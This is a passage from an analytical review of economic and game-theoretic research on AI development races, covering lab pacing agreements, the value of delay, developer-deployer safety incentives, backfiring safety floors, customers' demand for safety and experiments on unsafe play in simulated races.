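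These results take g as given, but AI companies do much of the safety research themselves. Each could free ride on the others' efforts, and a race might draw researchers and computing power away from safety work. The threshold might then advance most slowly when the firms are moving fastest.

### Secrecy and distrust

AI companies use their newest systems internally before releasing them. In an extension of the model, a firm's progress stays hidden, and brings neither profit nor risk, until the firm deploys it after a lag L. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond, and keeps it even if the rival then races too.

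Below the lower limit in the table, pacing fails with any lag, and above the upper limit it can survive any lag. Between the two limits, it survives only if the lag is short enough. With the invented numbers, pacing can survive a lag of nearly eight years at a hazard of 10 percent a year, about 17 months at 6 percent, and only three or four months at 5.2 percent. Secrecy therefore does the most damage where pacing is barely sustainable.

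A firm can therefore gain by letting outsiders see what it has built. The paper mentions that evaluators from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, could work inside a company and report on its internal progress. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, knowledge of rivals' capabilities could make the race more dangerous. Firms in that model could use the knowledge only to decide how much safety to give up, but in this one they can also use it to punish cheating. Disclosure may therefore help to maintain existing restraint, but still make a race more dangerous when no firm is holding back.

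*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both will have stopped by the point where the extra profit from another step no longer justifies the risk of disaster. If detection takes time, the first firm to stop stays where it is while its rival, unaware, gains on it and prolongs the risk. When detection is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race forever and disaster is certain.

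Firms may also suspect that a rival will never stop, whatever it sees. If they think this likely enough, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. When trust is at a middling level, faster detection can do harm because a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped first. In one example, a firm gives its rival only an 8 percent chance of being rational, which can be enough for both to stop because the assumed hazard is severe. The firms can stop together on an agreed date if detection takes more than about 2.3 periods on average. With somewhat faster detection, that agreement breaks down. Only when detection takes less than about 0.6 periods is a firm better off stopping first and counting on a quick response. Modest improvements in monitoring may therefore have no effect, or do harm, until monitoring is good enough for firms to rely on.

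### What a month of delay is worth

These two papers show when restraint is possible, but not how much difference it would make. Gan quantifies that difference in a three-lab model. Each lab chooses once how much of its computing power to devote to capability research, and cannot respond to its rivals during the race, or takeoff.

His central quantity is the value of a month, which is how much one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard. The cumulative hazard is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of H means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), so a hazard of 1.39 means a probability of 75 percent. At full racing speed the value of a month is 8.3 percent, so one extra month lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.083 and the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent.

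Delay helps because labs reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, a benefit of about 10.8 percent a month at racing speed. It also does harm, of about 2.6 percent, because labs spend longer with dangerous systems in use. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only do harm, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would want to slow down.

A lab accepts another month before the race ends only if the month's value reaches the lab's hurdle rate. Under a common rule, the hurdle rate is the discount rate, 0.25 percent a month. For a racing lab it is about 8.3 percent, made up of the discount rate, 0.50 percent for the hazard externality and 7.5 percent for the contest effect. Racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research. The common rule that lengthens their race from 18 months to 69 cuts the chance of catastrophe to 5.8 percent.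 If the rule also raises the share of computing power that every lab spends on safety from 5 percent to 25 percent, the chance falls to 4.1 percent.

A rule this strict is close to a halt, since it leaves 0.06 percent of computing power for capability research. The labs finish within six years only because their total computing power doubles every six months. A rule that could delay the labs by at most a year would achieve far less. The best such rule gives a takeoff of 30 months and a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

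### Dividing the effect between the two forces

To see how much each force contributes, Gan removes them one at a time.

| Forces at work | Hurdle, percent a month | Computing power for capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| Contest effect only | 2.75 | 3.1% | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75 | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25 | 0.06% | 6% |

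Removing the contest effect first lowers the probability from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the total reduction a common rule achieves. Removing the hazard externality first lowers it to 33 percent, and removing the contest effect then accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The contest effect's average share over the two orders is 65 percent.

The order matters because the two forces amplify each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard it creates gives three times as much weight to beating its rivals, relative to that hazard, as a lab that counts all of it. The contest adds 7.5 percentage points to the hurdle. Only 2.5 of these would remain if labs counted the whole hazard, and the other 5 exist only when both forces are present. The claim that most of the race is about the prize therefore fairly describes what would happen if the prize stopped depending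 on speed, but it overstates how much the prize contributes by itself.

The division also depends on how dangerous the technology is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest effect accounts for 69 percent of the reduction when it is counted first and 20 percent when it is counted second. The average is 44 percent, which makes the hazard externality the larger of the two.

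A more basic reason for caution about the contest effect is that Gan does not measure its strength. He assumes that labs race at a particular speed and then makes the contest just strong enough to explain it. At that strength, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize against a given rival by about 2.5. But labs might also hurry because they want revenue along the way, which the model omits, or because they underestimate the risk. If the assumed chance of catastrophe is below about 11.8 percent, discounting and the hazard externality alone would push labs past the assumed speed, so the contest would not be needed to explain it. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the chance at 5 to 10 percent, although those estimates are not conditional on a full-speed takeoff.

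### Where the numbers come from, and where they fail

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, gave the figures behind Gan's scenario only "for the sake of example", and the group said it was highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe. The group also guessed that a good system of risk limits would lower the 75 percent to about 40 percent. Gan uses this guess to set how quickly safety research reduces risk, assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would have the same effect.

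The calibration fails if the full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, because no strength of contest can then make the assumed racing speed an equilibrium. A shorter takeoff concentrates the same total danger into fewer months, so each extra month of exposure is more dangerous and delay is less valuable. The calibration also fails if the 12-month pause would leave the risk above about 49 percent, or if nearly all the danger (more than about 79 percent) comes from having powerful systems in use rather than from training stronger ones.

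The race can continue even when the calibration fails. If the strength of the contest stays at its main value and takeoff takes 9 or 12 months, labs race even harder, at the highest speed the model allows, with a risk of 77 to 79 percent. The outcome is more sensitive to how much a head start improves the odds of winning. Halving that effect lowers the risk of the race from 75 to 49 percent, and doubling it raises the risk to 81 percent. Customers who could easily switch to a later, better model would weaken the contest in this way.

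### One careful lab, open findings and the White House Accord

If one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common rule and the others are free to choose their own pace, those two cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls by 18 points to 57 percent. That drop is only 27 percent of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

When one lab slows down, its rivals don't always do the same. Their chances of winning improve, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe, which favours caution. But a month's head start also improves their odds by more than it did before. For small changes in speed, rivals slow down too if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times as large as the business each lab would keep without it, where N is the number of labs. With two labs this is always true. With three the prize must be more than 3 times as large, and with four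 more than 8 times, so rivals are less likely to follow one lab's example when there are more labs.

Full and immediate publication of capability findings works better than one lab's restraint because it removes both forces. With full publication, labs would give 0.06 percent of their computing power to capability research, compared with 0.33 percent if the only change were that the prize no longer depended on speed. The AI Futures Project proposes a narrower rule that would require companies to do a minimum amount of safety research and publish the results. A company that used the computing power reserved for safety on capability research instead would bear the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors, because it would have to publish what it found.

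In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise of internal controls and outside audits. The accord does not limit the speed of development, so in Gan's model each lab still faces the same hurdle of 8.3 percent and the race does not slow. The audits could still lower the risk by making labs do more for safety. If every lab raised the safety share of its computing power from 5 to 25 percent, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. It would fall further if labs did not respond to the extra safety by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing power. Similarly, if safety research became 25 percent more productive, the risk would fall to 63 percent if labs kept the same speed, but only to 66 percent once they sped up in response.

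A fall to 53.6 percent is not much worse than the 47 percent that a common rule with a one-year limit would achieve, so audits do better in the model than the phrase "does not slow the race" suggests. However, the Accord does not require a 25 percent safety share. The model probably also exaggerates how far labs would respond by racing. Labs that put 25 percent of their computing power into safety and 75 percent into capability research have none left for customers, which does them no harm in the model but would ruin a real company. The model also leaves out the direct purpose of audits, which is to find dangerous AI models and faulty controls.

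### Whether voluntary restraint can last

Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, while *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes conditions in which one would. They differ mostly because rivals in Gan's model have already fixed their speeds and cannot respond to a lab that breaks its promise, whereas rivals in the second model can speed up as soon as they notice. In both models, one firm cannot get the full benefit of restraint by slowing down alone, and in the second, firms that could slow down together may still race. The Accord could make a pledge on speed more credible if its auditors told rival companies about hidden progress, but it does not require audit results to be public.

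Gan himself reaches a similar conclusion in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models two countries that consider pausing frontier development together. Each pays to monitor the other and can restart if it finds cheating. A voluntary pause can hold if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs less than either country gains from the pause, although a race remains an equilibrium in this model too.

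The pause becomes harder to maintain as it goes on. Both sides keep adding computing power, so a country that cheats in the second year can advance faster than one that cheats in the first. In his example, the country that is behind would need 12 months at the start of the agreement to catch up with the leader's paused systems, but only 5.7 months after two years. The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. Once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, in month 19 of the pause, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the pause to almost 32 months, and doubling it would prevent an agreement from the start.

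In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a safe pace can last forever, because firms that pace keep developing and do not build up unused computing power for a sudden sprint. Whether this model fits AI companies depends partly on what they would do with the chips they stopped using for capability research, and on how evenly matched they are. If the country behind had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too soon for the pause to hold even at the start. If the same arithmetic applies to companies, close competitors would need much cheaper or faster monitoring than in the example for a pause to hold. The AI Futures Project thinks companies might agree on risk limits by themselves if they all trusted the same outside assessors, but it calls such an arrangement very fragile, since any company could leave and restart the race.

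## Models of developers and deployers in one supply chain

The models so far treat AI companies as rivals, but many of these companies also depend on one another. A travel agency that wants a chatbot for its customers will usually pay a developer for access to a language model and adapt it. The agency is a deployer, a company that adapts a developer's model or uses it in a product or service. Either company could prevent the chatbot from giving a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, but each would prefer the other to pay for doing so.

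### Deployers that compete on safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses the travel agency to illustrate a model in which one developer supplies several competing deployers. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training, then negotiates an access fee with each deployer separately. The deployers can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. Accidents cost the deployers money, through lost reputation or penalties, but cost the developer nothing directly. The model covers everyday failures, such as toxic output and unqualified advice, but not catastrophes.

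Suppose that doubling the amount of safety training halves the accident costs that training can prevent. Each deployer then brings its product up to a total safety level of

√(hA/λ),

where h is the size of the preventable accident costs, λ is the price of a unit of safety training, and A is how much profit a deployer loses when its own cost per sale rises. Part of that loss is business that goes to other deployers. The industry as a whole doesn't lose it, so the deployers spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit. This resembles the contest effect, except that here companies take customers from each other by being safer.

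By Tsoy's formulas, five deployers selling close substitutes (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical) each choose a safety level 91 percent above the one that would maximise industry profit. The excess is only 9 percent if the benchmark also counts customers' gains from cheaper products. Two such deployers would each choose a level 29 percent too high by the first benchmark and 6 percent too low by the second. Each of the five chooses a level about 20 percent lower than each of the two would, because competition shrinks profits and leaves each deployer less profit to protect.

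### Why the developer may spend too little

The developer benefits from safety only through the fees deployers pay. A safer model saves each deployer money, so the deployer will pay more for it. But by the time they negotiate, the developer has already paid for the safety work, so the deployer can hold out for part of the benefit. If the two have equal bargaining power and the fee is a flat subscription, the deployer keeps half of the benefit.

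Suppose also that the developer's training carries over imperfectly to each deployer's task, so that doubling the benefit takes four times as much data. The developer then collects only about a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. With five deployers and a fee for each token (the unit of text that models process), it collects about an eighth. A per-token fee reduces a deployer's sales as well as taking its money, so the developer can recover less of the benefit through such a fee. The deployers would together be willing to pay for the missing safety work, but they negotiate with the developer separately.

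The finished products may be just as safe despite this shortfall. As long as the deployers do some safety training themselves, each tops up the developer's work to the same total. The shortfall wastes money because five companies separately do work that one could have done for all of them. Final safety depends on the developer only when it serves so many deployers that it does all the safety work itself. It may then spend more on safety than is best for the industry, because each deployer will pay to avoid falling behind rivals that have the safer model.

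### What regulation changes in Tsoy's model

A minimum safety level for finished products has no effect if the deployers already meet it. A higher minimum makes the products safer, and the developer never responds by doing less. A minimum for the developer's own model, enforced by an audit, leads the deployers to spend less on safety, but never so much less that the finished products become less safe. As long as the deployers still add safety work of their own, a moderate requirement on the developer leaves final safety unchanged and raises industry profit by removing duplicated work. To make the products safer, the regulator would have to require more of the developer than the deployers already achieve by themselves.

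Fines and subsidies also raise safety. A fine that doubles the preventable accident costs raises the deployers' safety level by 41 percent. A subsidy should go to the deployers while they are topping up, and otherwise to the developer. But fines and strict minimums reduce profits, so deployers may decide not to use AI, or the developer may leave the market. Tsoy also assumes that regulators can measure safety and enforce the rules perfectly.

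Shifting part of the existing liability from deployers to the developer changes only the fee the developer charges them, which rises to cover it. Adding new liability usually increases safety spending. But it can reduce that spending if most accidents would happen no matter how much the companies spent, because the extra cost then mainly reduces the profits that made safety worth paying for.

### A safety floor that makes products less safe

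Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, reach a less comfortable conclusion about rules for deployers. In their model, a developer brings a system to some level of safety, b₀, and a deployer then raises it to a final level, b₁. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. With an equal split and convenient numbers, the payoffs are

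developer: b₁ − b₀²

deployer: b₁ − (b₁ − b₀)².

The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the last. The deployer adds 0.5 whatever it receives, because any further improvement would cost more than it earns. The developer therefore knows that all of its safety work will reach the final product, and it also adds 0.5. Final safety is 1.0 and each company earns 0.75.

Suppose a regulator now requires the deployer, and only the deployer, to reach a safety level of at least 0.9. The developer can then do no safety work and rely on the deployer to meet the floor. The developer's payoff rises from 0.75 to 0.90, while the deployer earns only 0.09, which is still better than leaving the market. Final safety falls from 1.0 to 0.9.

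| Floor on developer | Floor on deployer | Developer's safety level | Final safety | Developer earns | Deployer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| None | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| None | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

In this example, any floor between 0.75 and 1.0 that applies only to the deployer backfires. Below 0.75, the developer would lose more revenue by doing nothing than it would save. Above 1.0, the floor makes the product safer, but the developer leaves the deployer with no profit. A floor of 0.5 on the developer restores final safety to 1.0.

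The last row shows that floors on both companies can make the product safer and raise both companies' payoffs. The companies could not have reached this result with a promise. If the developer went up to 0.6 without regulation, the deployer would stop at 1.1 instead of 1.2, because it would earn 0.85 rather than 0.84. The developer would then earn 0.74, less than it did at the start. Laufer and his co-authors compare this to a prisoner's dilemma and describe regulation as a commitment device, which gives companies another reason to ask for regulation. The best pair of floors in this example is 1.0 and 2.0, which gives each company a payoff of 1.

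The example holds the revenue split fixed, but a real deployer facing a payoff of 0.09 would probably demand a larger share. In the full model, the companies bargain over the split once they know the regulation, and Laufer and colleagues report that regulation can still backfire under several standard bargaining rules. They also prove that, for every fixed split in which both companies get something, some floor on the deployer backfires. The range of such floors is wider when the developer's share is larger. In a version where companies invest in performance as well as safety, some floors again backfire and some pairs of floors benefit both sides.

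### Which model fits the industry

The two models give different results for safety floors on deployers because the developer profits from safety work in different ways. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer earns more only if the final product becomes safer, so its safety work earns nothing once a floor fixes the final safety level. In Tsoy's model, the developer earns more because its work saves the deployers money, and they still value that saving when a regulator fixes the final level.

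Whether a floor would backfire therefore depends partly on contracts. If the developer can negotiate a higher fee for a model that needs less safety work, it still has an incentive to do that work itself. If deployers pay the same list price however much safety work the model needs, or agreed to a revenue split in advance, the developer can leave the work to them. A large bank that negotiates its own contract is closer to the first case, and a small company that signs up online is closer to the second.

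Both models assume that a deployer can make up for whatever the developer neglects, at its own expense. This is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad legal advice, but less reasonable for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. A deployer such as a travel agency has neither the expertise to test for that danger nor the access needed to retrain the model. For such dangers, a minimum standard that applies only to deployers may be impossible to meet.

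Neither model includes a race between developers. Tsoy suggests that a second developer would lower the fees but leave safety spending unchanged, as long as switching between developers is costly. However, safety work causes no delay in Tsoy's model, so this result doesn't apply to the pressure to release before a rival does.

### Can customers tell which AI is safer?

Where no regulator penalises unsafe products, the incentives in both models depend on customers noticing which products are unsafe. Economists call a market in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones a "market for lemons", after American slang for a faulty car. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) simulated one in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*. Participants did tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews. In each round they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems,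 some of which were bad.

Without information about quality, participants used AI too little when most of the systems were good and too much when many were bad. They learned only slightly from experience. When they could see each system's accuracy, they avoided most of the bad ones, and the improvement was enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. Even participants who saw both measures of quality delegated only about 58 percent of their decisions to systems that were right 90 percent of the time.

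The experiment concerned accuracy, which is easier to judge than safety because users see mistakes often. Someone can use a model for years without learning whether it would help a stranger commit fraud. Customers may not even know how a company treats their own data. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants. More than 80 percent were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but about 60 percent didn't know whether their assistant trained on those conversations.

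### What customers will pay for

People do say they would pay to protect themselves. Zou asked respondents to choose between subscriptions with different prices and features. On average, they valued keeping human reviewers out of their conversations at $11.20 a month, avoiding sponsored answers at $6.46 and keeping their conversations out of training at $2.97. For highly sensitive tasks, the value of keeping reviewers out rose to $15.24. These choices were hypothetical, and only 18 percent of respondents had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

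*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) reports an experiment in which people bid for a label that guaranteed their data would not leak. Their average bid was close to the amount that would have been best for them financially. This suggests people will pay a sensible price for protection they can trust, although no real AI company can offer a complete guarantee.

Trust may bring a company more customers without letting it charge each of them more. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of attitudes to AI agents, people who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay for such a service. Among those willing to pay, trust did not predict how much they would pay. If so, safety spending could still be profitable, but only through extra sales.

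Customers also care more about some kinds of safety than others. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia choose between AI systems designed around different ethical principles. Privacy came first, followed by fairness, transparency, trust and avoiding harm, although the gap between third and fifth place was too small to mean much. Sustainability and solidarity came last. The largest group, 47 percent of participants, showed no particular preference for any principle except responsibility. The experiment did not include prices, so it shows only what people preferred when it cost them nothing.

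There is less evidence on business customers. *State of AI* (2026), an analysis of usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, found that buyers use expensive models heavily when those models are more capable or reliable. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a 1 percent price cut raises business use by slightly more than 1 percent in the short run, and finds that demand for intelligence varies widely between applications. Neither study measures what businesses pay for safety specifically.

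More expensive models seem to be safer in at least one respect. *Lumen-bench* (2026) tested how often models took harmful actions when they had software tools, and the most expensive group had the lowest median rate. But expensive models also tend to be more capable, so their buyers may be getting the extra safety without asking for it. *Lumen-bench* treats the price comparison as descriptive.

Some companies do ask about safety. VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's safety obsession became enterprise AI's killer feature* quotes an engineering director at the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks, who praises Anthropic for giving safety and security more priority than other developers do. His company also reported developing features 20 to 30 percent faster with Anthropic's model, so it had another reason to buy. Lee (2026) argues in *AI Vendor Race*, an analysis for the consultancy Gartner,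 that good safeguards help technology companies close sales faster. Yet the chief executives of those companies ranked AI security and risk lowest among their urgent priorities.

### When the harm falls on strangers

The prices in these studies are for safeguards that protect the buyer. Customers have much less reason to pay for safeguards that protect other people. In the voice-cloning example, the customer is the swindler, who would prefer a product without the safeguard.

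Contracts between developers and deployers don't fill this gap. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that such contracts divide losses between the two companies but do nothing for the person harmed. It also argues, following the legal economist Steven Shavell, that when several parties can each reduce a risk, any party that bears none of the loss will do too little to reduce it. This is compatible with Tsoy's result that shifting liability changes only the fee, because that result covers only losses the companies already bear between them, not losses to third parties.

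Suppose that, in the worked example, customers pay only a tenth as much for safety as before because most of the harm falls on others. Without regulation, final safety drops from 1.0 to 0.1. The range of deployer floors that backfire shrinks in proportion, to between 0.075 and 0.1, so almost any serious floor would make the product safer. However, the risk of driving companies away grows, because both companies now leave the market if the floor is above 0.4, compared with 4 before. Real products also earn money by being useful, so they could tolerate a higher floor than this, but a regulator would still need to know roughly how much of that money the required safety work would use up.

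## Experiments with people and language models in a simulated race

In the models described so far, firms work out their best choice and take it. Real decision-makers may instead copy whatever seems to work, or react to a rival without calculating. The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, and his collaborators have simulated races between imitators since 2019. In later experiments, paid volunteers and language models took part in much the same race.

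### Copying whoever earns most

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes a population of 100 virtual developers who race in pairs over many rounds. In each round, a developer either plays safe, which gives up some of its payoff and moves it one step, or plays unsafe, which gives up nothing and moves it s steps (s > 1). The two share a small benefit every round, and whoever finishes first takes a much larger prize. Unsafe play can cause a setback that wipes out a developer's earnings. The chance of a setback rises with the share of unsafe moves, up to a maximum p for a developer that never plays safe.

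In evolutionary game theory models, a developer occasionally compares its earnings with another's and tends to copy the strategy that earns more. Strategies that earn more therefore spread without anyone having to calculate which is best.

In a short race, the prize matters far more than the benefits along the way. If s is 1.5 and the prize is 100, an unsafe developer needs two-thirds of the time a safe one does, so its prize counts for 1.5 times as much per unit of time. The table gives each developer's expected earnings over the time a safe race takes, leaving out the small benefits.

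| Maximum risk of a setback | Both play safe | Safe against an unsafe rival | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both play unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 0 | 135 | 67.5 |
| 60% | 50 | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| 90% | 50 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |

At a risk of 10 percent, both developers earn more if both are unsafe. Han and colleagues call this the innovation zone. It ends at a risk of 1 − 1/s, or 33 percent here, above which two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones. At 60 percent the developers face a prisoner's dilemma, and at 90 percent a stag hunt in which safe play usually spreads without help. Unsafe play tends to take over as long as it earns more in a population split evenly between the strategies, which is true up to a risk of 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 percent. Han and colleagues see a need for rules only between 33 and 78 percent, which they call the dilemma zone. Below it, a rule would be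 over-regulation because it would stop developers from taking risks that pay off on average, and above it, a rule would change nothing.

What counts as over-regulation depends on whose losses are included. Han and colleagues also modeled setbacks that hit the other racers too and found the same three zones, but they left out people outside the race. If outsiders lose h times what the developer loses in each setback, the lower limit falls to (1 − 1/s)/(1 + h). The innovation zone then ends at 17 percent instead of 33 if outsiders lose as much as the developer, and at about 3 percent if they lose nine times as much. A regulator who wanted to use these zones would therefore have to estimate the externality first.

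Reciprocity has surprisingly little effect in the short race. Some virtual developers start safe and then copy their rival's last move, a strategy that often sustains cooperation in repeated games. In this race, copying a rival's unsafe first move comes too late, because the rival already has a lead that the copier never makes up, and any lead wins the whole prize. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the threat of retaliation could sustain a slow pace partly because a small lead brought only a small advantage.

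In long races, the earnings along the way outweigh the distant prize. Detecting unsafe developers becomes useful, because a developer that is caught loses that round's income, and this income is most of what it has to lose. In a short race, the same penalty barely affects whether developers play safe. Long races also produce the opposite problem, in which developers play safe even though they would all earn more by taking risks.

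### Slowing rivals down or helping them along

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, then added two strategies that let developers change their rivals' speed. A punisher slows down any rival that played unsafe in the previous round, and a rewarder speeds up a rival that played safe. Both play safe themselves and give up some of their own speed to punish or reward. In real life, punishment might mean reporting misconduct to the authorities or refusing to collaborate, and a reward might mean sharing knowledge or staff.

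Punishment works best when it is severe. If the punisher can stop an unsafe rival completely, punishment has the advantage over unsafe play throughout the dilemma zone, even if the punisher has to stop too. Weaker punishment has this advantage in only part of the zone. In ordinary social dilemmas, by contrast, punishment usually has to do little harm to the punisher before it helps. But when punishment is strong and does the punisher little harm, it also spreads in the innovation zone, where it suppresses risks that the developers would have been better off taking.

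Rewards avoid that side effect, but they have a free-rider problem. A safe developer that accepts rewards and never gives any always does better than one that gives them, so rewarders stay rare. Rewarders can still help unsafe developers switch to safe play, provided a reward speeds up the recipient more than it slows the giver. If a reward adds 0.6 to the recipient's speed and takes 0.1 from the giver's, two rewarders each move at 1.5, as fast as unsafe developers. By the paper's formula, rewarding then has the advantage over unsafe play once the risk passes 67 percent, compared with 78 percent for safe play without rewards. When the simulation included both kinds of incentive, punishment prevailed over rewards.

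Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice while nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and that punishment is more effective once the danger is clearly high. The model behind this advice includes only some of the people who could be hurt. It also assumes that faster development is harmless as long as each step is safe, whereas in Gan's model much of the benefit of delay comes from giving safety research time to catch up.

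A third arrangement punishes only developers that promise to be safe and then break the promise. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) compares this with sanctions on everyone. Both reduce unsafe play in the dilemma zone, but only sanctions on everyone suppress useful risk-taking in the innovation zone. A real company could avoid the penalty by never making the promise, so it would need a reason to make it, such as customers or partners who insist on it.

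### A race for two pounds

Elias Fernández Domingos and Han then tested the race on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited volunteers online, paired them anonymously, and told each to act for a company competing for "technological supremacy". The main analysis covers 338 people. A safe move took a player 1 step forward and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

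Players also earned a few points each round, always 1.4 more for an unsafe move than for a safe one. The winner, or both players in a tie, then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, for a player who had made only unsafe moves, and proportionally lower for one who had mixed safe and unsafe moves. In the theory, these three levels fall in the innovation, dilemma and compliance zones, respectively.

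The results did not support the hypotheses that Domingos and Han had registered before collecting the data. They expected people to play safer at 90 percent than at 60, but from the second round on, people chose unsafe about as often at 90 percent (56.4 percent of the time) as at 60 (55.8 percent). They also expected a person's appetite for risk, which they measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it did not.

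The researchers added the 10 percent risk group later, after seeing that people were not behaving as the original model predicted. Unsafe play was higher in that group, at 64.0 percent, and its difference from each of the other groups was barely statistically significant. One caption in the paper reverses the direction, but the averages are clear. The later group also differed in other ways. South Africans made up 69 percent of it, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent risk group. In regressions that control for nationality and other traits, the risk level has no significant effect.

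The rules may explain why such a large change in risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, a player who also stays safe ties and earns 59 points. A player who makes one unsafe move wins the whole prize, and because the risk depends on the share of unsafe moves, the chance of a setback is only 10 percent even in the most dangerous group. That player can expect about 99 points, or about 103 in the 60 percent group. Everyone therefore had a strong reason to make at least one unsafe move, and the expected score from a single unsafe move hardly differed across the three risk levels.

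People were also much less consistent than the theory predicts. In its standard setting, the evolutionary model predicts unsafe play of about 99, 98 and 2 percent at the three risk levels. Domingos and Han could fit the observed figures only by assuming a lot of noise and a very weak tendency to copy success. The fitted model roughly matches the pattern, but because it needed these assumptions, the match is not much evidence that people think the way the model assumes.

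### What the players reacted to

After the hypotheses failed, Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions from the second round onward. The clearest was that people tended to copy their opponent's previous move. In the fullest regression, an unsafe move by the opponent in the previous round has a coefficient of 0.607 (p = 0.002). This multiplies the odds of playing unsafe by about 1.8, which would raise a 50 percent chance of playing unsafe to 65 percent. A simpler regression gives a coefficient of 0.832.

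The preregistered form of the regression, which allows each pair its own general level of unsafe play, gives a coefficient of only 0.282 (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players were reckless for a shared reason. Domingos and Han also warn against reading any of these coefficients as the effect of one move on the next, since each player's moves depend on everything earlier in the race.

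Falling behind gets top billing in the paper's title, but the evidence for it is weaker. The coefficient on being a step ahead is −0.296 (p = 0.048), which would take someone from a 50 percent chance of playing unsafe to 43 percent. Without an allowance for the player's first move it shrinks to −0.238 and is no longer significant (p = 0.113). It also applies only when both players chose safe in the previous round. Adding up the other coefficients in the same regression gives the rest of the picture:

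| Moves in the previous round | Coefficient for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both safe | −0.30 |
| Player safe, opponent unsafe | −0.08 |
| Player unsafe, opponent safe | +0.17 |
| Both unsafe | +0.21 |

Being ahead was clearly associated with safer play in only the first of these four cases, and after a player's own unsafe move it was associated with more unsafe play. In the simpler regression, which does not separate the four cases, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe play, but the association was not statistically significant.

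Domingos and Han attribute the effect they did find to fear of falling behind, but the payment rule could also explain it. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone too far behind to catch up could play unsafe without risk and earn 1.4 more points per round. A real company in last place still faces risk, because its system can fail or do harm even if it isn't the most advanced.

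People who began with an unsafe move were also slightly more likely to play unsafe later. The coefficient is 0.291 (p < 0.05), but it drops to 0.217 and becomes only marginally significant when the regression includes the full history. Together, these factors explain very little of the variation between decisions.

It is unclear how far these results apply to AI companies. The players were strangers with two pounds at stake and about 20 minutes to spend, while a company has a reputation, lawyers, and staff who may object or leave. Reputation could make a company more careful than an anonymous volunteer, but the need to raise money could make it less careful.

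A bigger problem is that the experiment had no hazard externality, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The experiment also did not vary the rivalry. Every player had a competitor and every prize went to whoever was ahead, so the results don't show how much of the unsafe play came from competition and how much from the extra 1.4 points a round, which players would have wanted even without a rival. Separating these effects would require a second group whose prize did not depend on finishing first. To measure the hazard externality, the experiment would also need a group in which one player's setback wiped out the other's earnings as well.

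The experiment bears indirectly on monitoring. Both players saw every move, the score and the accumulated risk after each round, far more than AI companies know about each other, yet more than half of all moves were still unsafe. The players could not talk, sign agreements or fine each other, so they could respond to an unsafe move only by making one themselves. Domingos and Han leave commitments, liability and coordinated slowdowns to future experiments.

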